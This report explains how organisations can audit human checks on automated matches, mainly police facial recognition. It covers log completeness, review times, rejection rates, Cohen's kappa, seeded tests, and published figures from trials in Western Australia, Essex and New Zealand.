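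Financial regulators have so far mostly addressed AI in general terms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which firms would list their uses of AI, assess how much harm each could do, and match their testing and human oversight to that risk. Neither approach includes a specific rule for sanctions alerts. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on sanctions controls, which have applied since 30 December 2025, firms should have procedures for investigating alerts.

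OFAC can penalise a company that didn't know it was dealing with a listed person, so a bank is liable for a missed match whether an analyst or a program closed the alert. A cautious bank could let the program close only alerts with a clear contradiction, such as birth dates 30 years apart in reliable documents, and send the rest to analysts.

When a program closes an alert, the record should give the program's version, the data it compared, the contradiction it found and the name of the manager who allowed it to close that type of alert. Language models can write a fluent explanation for each decision, so a well-written note is weaker evidence than it used to be that an analyst looked at the case. If an analyst approves such notes in batches of 200, the record should show that she approved a batch, and not list her as the reviewer of each alert.

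## Testing whether the human check works

An auditor who sees "batch of 200" in a record will immediately suspect a weak check. Most weak checks are harder to spot, because a reviewer who barely glances at two faces leaves almost the same record as one who compares them carefully. An organisation can look for signs of weak checking in how complete its records are, how long decisions take, how often reviewers reject a match, how often they agree, and how cases turn out. To measure how many false matches reviewers catch, it also needs cases with known answers.

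### Completeness of records

An auditor should start from the software's own log and look for the record of each search. Suppose the unit that searched for the man at the bank has 480 records with every field filled in, but the log lists 500 searches. An auditor who looked only at the records would find nothing wrong. The 20 searches without records may include some that someone preferred not to document.

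The reason a reviewer enters for a match can be worthless even though the field is filled in. If Brandt gave "nostrils the same shape" as her reason for 40 different suspects, she probably pasted it. A text search will find repeated phrases quickly, but an auditor has to open the images to see whether a reason fits the faces.

### Time per decision

If the log shows that Lowe confirmed 30 matches in four seconds each, he can't have compared the faces feature by feature.

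The average review time can hide very quick decisions. If a reviewer makes nine decisions in four seconds each and leaves a tenth open for an hour over lunch, the mean is about six minutes. The median, four seconds, is more useful. The auditor should also look at confirmations separately from rejections, because a reviewer can often reject an obviously different face at a glance.

Fast confirmations are a good reason to re-examine those cases, but review time is a poor target for staff because reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before confirming.

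### Share of matches rejected

If reviewers confirm 95% of the matches they see, the software may be very good or the reviewers may be inattentive. Both of these units reject 50 of 1,000 proposed matches:

| | Good software, careful reviewers | Weak software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True matches proposed | 960 | 800 |
| False matches proposed | 40 | 200 |
| True matches rejected | 10 | 0 |
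| False matches rejected | 40 | 50 |
| False matches confirmed | 0 | 150 |

The rejection rate is 5% in both, yet almost one in six confirmed matches in the second unit is wrong.

The share of alerts that reviewers should reject depends on how often the software is wrong. When South Wales Police first used live face recognition, at a football final in Cardiff in 2017, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts were incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. Reviewers should have rejected 97% of those alerts. By 2022, the force recorded no incorrect alerts, so a perfect reviewer would have rejected none.

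Changes in the rejection rate are more informative. If a unit lowers its threshold or starts to accept blurred probes, the software will propose more false matches and rejections should rise. If they don't, the reviewers are probably confirming more of the false matches.

When a search returns a list of candidates, the auditor should count searches, not candidates. A reviewer who always confirms the top face on a list of ten rejects 90% of candidates but still ends every search with a suspect.

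### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who confirm nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the faces. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each confirms. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose Brandt and Lowe judge the same 100 candidates:

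| | Lowe confirms | Lowe does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt confirms | 85 | 5 |
| Brandt does not confirm | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 cases, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each confirms 90% of the candidates, so by chance they would both confirm 81% and both decline 1%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement because most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

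Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If Brandt and Lowe both confirmed 45 candidates, both declined 45 and disagreed on ten, they would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.80. An auditor therefore can't fairly compare the kappa of a unit that sees mostly true matches with that of a unit that sees an even mix. If both reviewers confirm every case, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

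Kappa can be high even when the human check is failing. It is 1 if Lowe copies Brandt, and high if the same lookalikes fool both of them. The calculation should use the initial answers that each reviewer gave alone, and it must include candidates that the first reviewer rejected. A kappa near zero is easier to interpret, because it means either that at least one reviewer is doing little better than guessing or that the two are applying different standards.

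### Later outcomes

Case outcomes come closest to showing whether the police had the right person, which is the question that matters. Fargo's monthly review includes outcomes, and Detroit had to look back at old warrant cases. However, many outcomes never become available.

Suppose a unit confirmed 60 matches last year. Other evidence later showed that 38 were right and two were wrong, but nobody knows whether the other 20 were right. The unit could report an error rate of 5%, or two in 40. The rate across all 60 would be 3% if every unknown match were right and 37% if every one were wrong, so the unit should report the number of unknown cases next to the rate.

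The unknown cases may also differ from the rest, because not every innocent person can prove an alibi. Outcomes provide almost no information about true matches that reviewers rejected.

### Seeded tests

A *seeded test* is a case with a known answer that an auditor places unannounced in a reviewer's normal work. To build one, the auditor takes a probe from a solved case in which fingerprints or other evidence established who the person was. She runs the search with that person's photographs hidden, so every candidate is wrong and the list contains the closest lookalikes the software could find. If she leaves the photographs in, the test has a right answer, provided the software lists the person.

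The test needs both cases with a correct match and cases without one. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass by confirming everything or by rejecting everything.

The number of tests determines what the organisation can claim. If a reviewer's true error rate on non-matches is *p*, the chance that she makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

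*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 tests, that is 4.9%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the organisation needs 299 tests without a single error. Each error raises the limit:

| Known non-matches tested | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Identifying a poor reviewer takes far fewer tests than proving that a reviewer is good. A reviewer who accepts 21% of false matches, as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did with the hardest pairs, has a 9% chance of completing ten tests of that difficulty without an error and a less than 1% chance of completing 20.

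The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real work. If thirty people judge the same ten pairs, their 300 answers cover only those ten, and another ten might be much harder. If five reviewers each take 60 different tests, the 300 results support a claim about the unit's average performance, but one of the five could still be poor. Tests that use sharp portraits will overstate how well reviewers perform if they normally see camera footage.

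Reviewers may also recognise a test from an odd case number or an old photograph and then take more care than usual. Whoever runs the tests needs a reliable way to stop the results before they reach a detective, who could otherwise investigate an innocent person.

### Western Australia's two error rates

Western Australia Police scanned faces from marked vans between June and October 2026 and compared them with a list of wanted people, registered sex offenders and others. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the force's figures for the first three months, and the WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page gives the final ones.

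| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police publish the share of scanned faces that led to an incorrect alert, about one in 153,000, and call it evidence of high accuracy. This rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about one in 32. Eurasia Review recommends publishing both rates, along with the interventions that followed the alerts.

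Dividing errors by the number of faces scanned makes almost any system look good in a crowd. Even software that never raised an alert would have an error rate of zero. In England, Essex Police reported one false alert in 383,356 match attempts, which Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* presents as 99.9997% accuracy. The system raised only 61 alerts, so the error rate per alert was 1.6%, and one error in 61 is too little evidence to estimate the true rate well. Essex later paused its deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

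Western Australia's numbers are also too small to rule out chance as the reason for its improvement. Only one of the 83 alerts in the trial's last months was incorrect, compared with eight of the 209 before them. If the nine errors had been spread at random across all 292 alerts, the last 83 would have included at most one error about one time in five.

### What counted as incorrect

The police website doesn't define an incorrect alert. The term most likely means that officers spoke to someone and found that he was not the person on the list. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report, quotes police commissioner Col Blanch as saying that all nine incorrect alerts led to an interaction and none to an arrest.

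The WA Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires a trained operator and the officer in the street to confirm every alert before any action. If officers followed that rule, and if stopping someone counts as action, the operator and the officer both wrongly confirmed the match before each of those nine conversations. But the website also describes speaking to the person as the way to verify an alert. By that description, the check worked, because all nine conversations ended without an arrest.

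Knowing how many alerts operators rejected on screen would help to settle this. If they rejected some and the police left those out of the nine, the software's error rate was higher than 3.1%. If they rejected none, the two people looking at the pictures didn't stop any errors before an officer approached someone.

A British government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), has separate columns for incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions. If it listed ten incorrect alerts and two incorrect interventions, for example, people would have stopped eight errors. This comparison is the simplest published measure of a human check on live alerts, and any police force could publish the same two counts.

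Some alerts remain unresolved because the person disappears into the crowd. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) divides both true and false alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed. On 12 December 2025, the force counted 15 alerts as true but had confirmed only 13. That day's false alert rate was zero, but it would be 13% if the two unconfirmed alerts were wrong. In Western Australia, there were 292 alerts, but the arrests, sex offenders, welfare checks and incorrect alerts add up to 287. That leaves at least five alerts unexplained if each had one outcome, and probably more if some sex offenders were also arrested.

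Civil Liberties Australia proposed measuring errors by court outcomes instead. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, argued that the error rate will be known only when the 122 arrested people have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. He is right that the police should follow cases to the end, but the share of arrests without a conviction is not a rate of false matches, because a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly.

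None of these figures covers people on the list who walked past without triggering an alert. The system immediately deletes images of anyone who doesn't trigger one, which protects the privacy of people not on the list but makes it impossible to count the misses afterwards. To count misses, the police would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

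The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested live face recognition in 25 New Zealand stores from February to September 2024. It used the technology to identify people a store had put on a watchlist for serious harmful behaviour, such as violence. Two trained staff members had to verify each match before anyone acted on it.

The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, published his inquiry into the trial in June 2025. The cameras made about 226 million face scans, many of them repeat scans of the same shoppers, and the system raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 and left 534, or 31%, unconfirmed.

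If every unconfirmed alert had been wrong, the error rate would have been 0.00024% of faces, less than half the rate in Western Australia. As a share of alerts, the error rate would have been 31%, ten times the rate in Western Australia. The true rate was probably lower, because staff may have been unable to confirm some correct alerts because the shopper had already left.

The two-person rule didn't prevent every mistake. In the best-known case, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly took a woman for someone on the watchlist, and Foodstuffs blamed human error. An auditor would most want to know whether two people had each compared the faces or one had relied on the other, but that explanation doesn't cover this. During the trial, the company raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5%, which should have reduced false alerts, but staff could still compare faces carelessly.

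Webster found the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, and said the company should make improvements before any permanent or wider use. A store that wants to show its staff catch false matches would still need seeded tests.

### What outside auditors have found

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to the legal news site Local Government Lawyer. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with data protection rules in live facial recognition than in searches of recorded images. This is worrying because a search of recorded images can supply the only reason to suspect someone, while a live alert usually concerns a person the police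 already want.

At Leicestershire Police, one of the five, the ICO audited only the use of face recognition on recorded images. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* says the regulator told the force to cover its searches of the Police National Database in its face recognition policy. The force had used the technology for more than ten years.

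A data protection audit can establish whether a force has a policy, trains its staff and deletes images on time, but it depends heavily on what the police disclose. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it had only just learned of bias in the national database's search software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A laboratory test had found the bias, which reading policies would not have revealed.

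The police inspectorate for England and Wales looked more closely at what officers do with results, though its November 2026 report covers only searches of recorded images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators didn't know that a result was intelligence and needed further enquiries. Inspectors also found probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, and a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch adds that forces were not recording how they used the technology. Without those records, nobody can calculate what share of all searches the "small number" represents.

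Independent evaluation matters most when the results are unwelcome. The WA Police Force promised independent audits in its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) but is evaluating its live facial recognition trial internally. In *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*, Biometric Update doubts that the evaluation will contradict the force, which has already declared the trial a success. Publishing the underlying counts would let others check the conclusion.

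### An audit plan for 500 searches a year

An organisation of this size can check every log entry and follow every confirmed match, but it can't test its reviewers often enough to prove a very low error rate. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, though an agency whose matches lead to arrests may want stricter ones.

| Part of the audit | Work in one year | Result that should stop use |
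|---|---|---|
| Records | Compare all 500 log entries with the records. Read 60 at random, plus every case that led to an arrest or a penalty | Someone acted on a match without the required checks |
| Seeded tests | 60 searches without a right answer and 30 with one | Both reviewers confirmed the same wrong person in two tests |
| Outcomes | Follow up every confirmed match after three months and again after a year | An arrest or penalty rested on the match alone |

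The 90 seeded tests add seven or eight searches a month. Each should go through the whole procedure, with two reviewers working independently, so that the audit produces a score for each person and one for the pair. If the pair makes no errors in the 60 tests that contain no correct match, the organisation's rate of false confirmations in such searches is probably below 5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take five years of error-free results, and a major software update during that time would make the older tests a poor guide to current performance.

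Stopping all action on matches after a single failed test would be too strict. A pair of reviewers that wrongly confirms someone in only 1% of test searches has a 45% chance of failing at least one test in 60. Its chance of failing two or more is 12%, compared with 81% for a pair with a 5% error rate. After one failure, the auditor should recheck both reviewers' recent confirmations. After two, the organisation should stop acting on matches.

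The auditor should come from outside the unit and not report to anyone who needs the searches to succeed. A small police force could exchange auditors with another force, as long as the visiting auditor can read the software's log directly and isn't limited to files the unit selects. The person who builds the seeded tests must not share the answers with the reviewers or their supervisor. A regulator or oversight board should receive the counts, including the number of unknown outcomes.

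The organisation should find the cause, correct it and recheck the confirmed matches that the same fault could have affected. Only then should it run 60 new tests in which no candidate is the correct match, and it should restart only if the pair confirms nobody in any of them.
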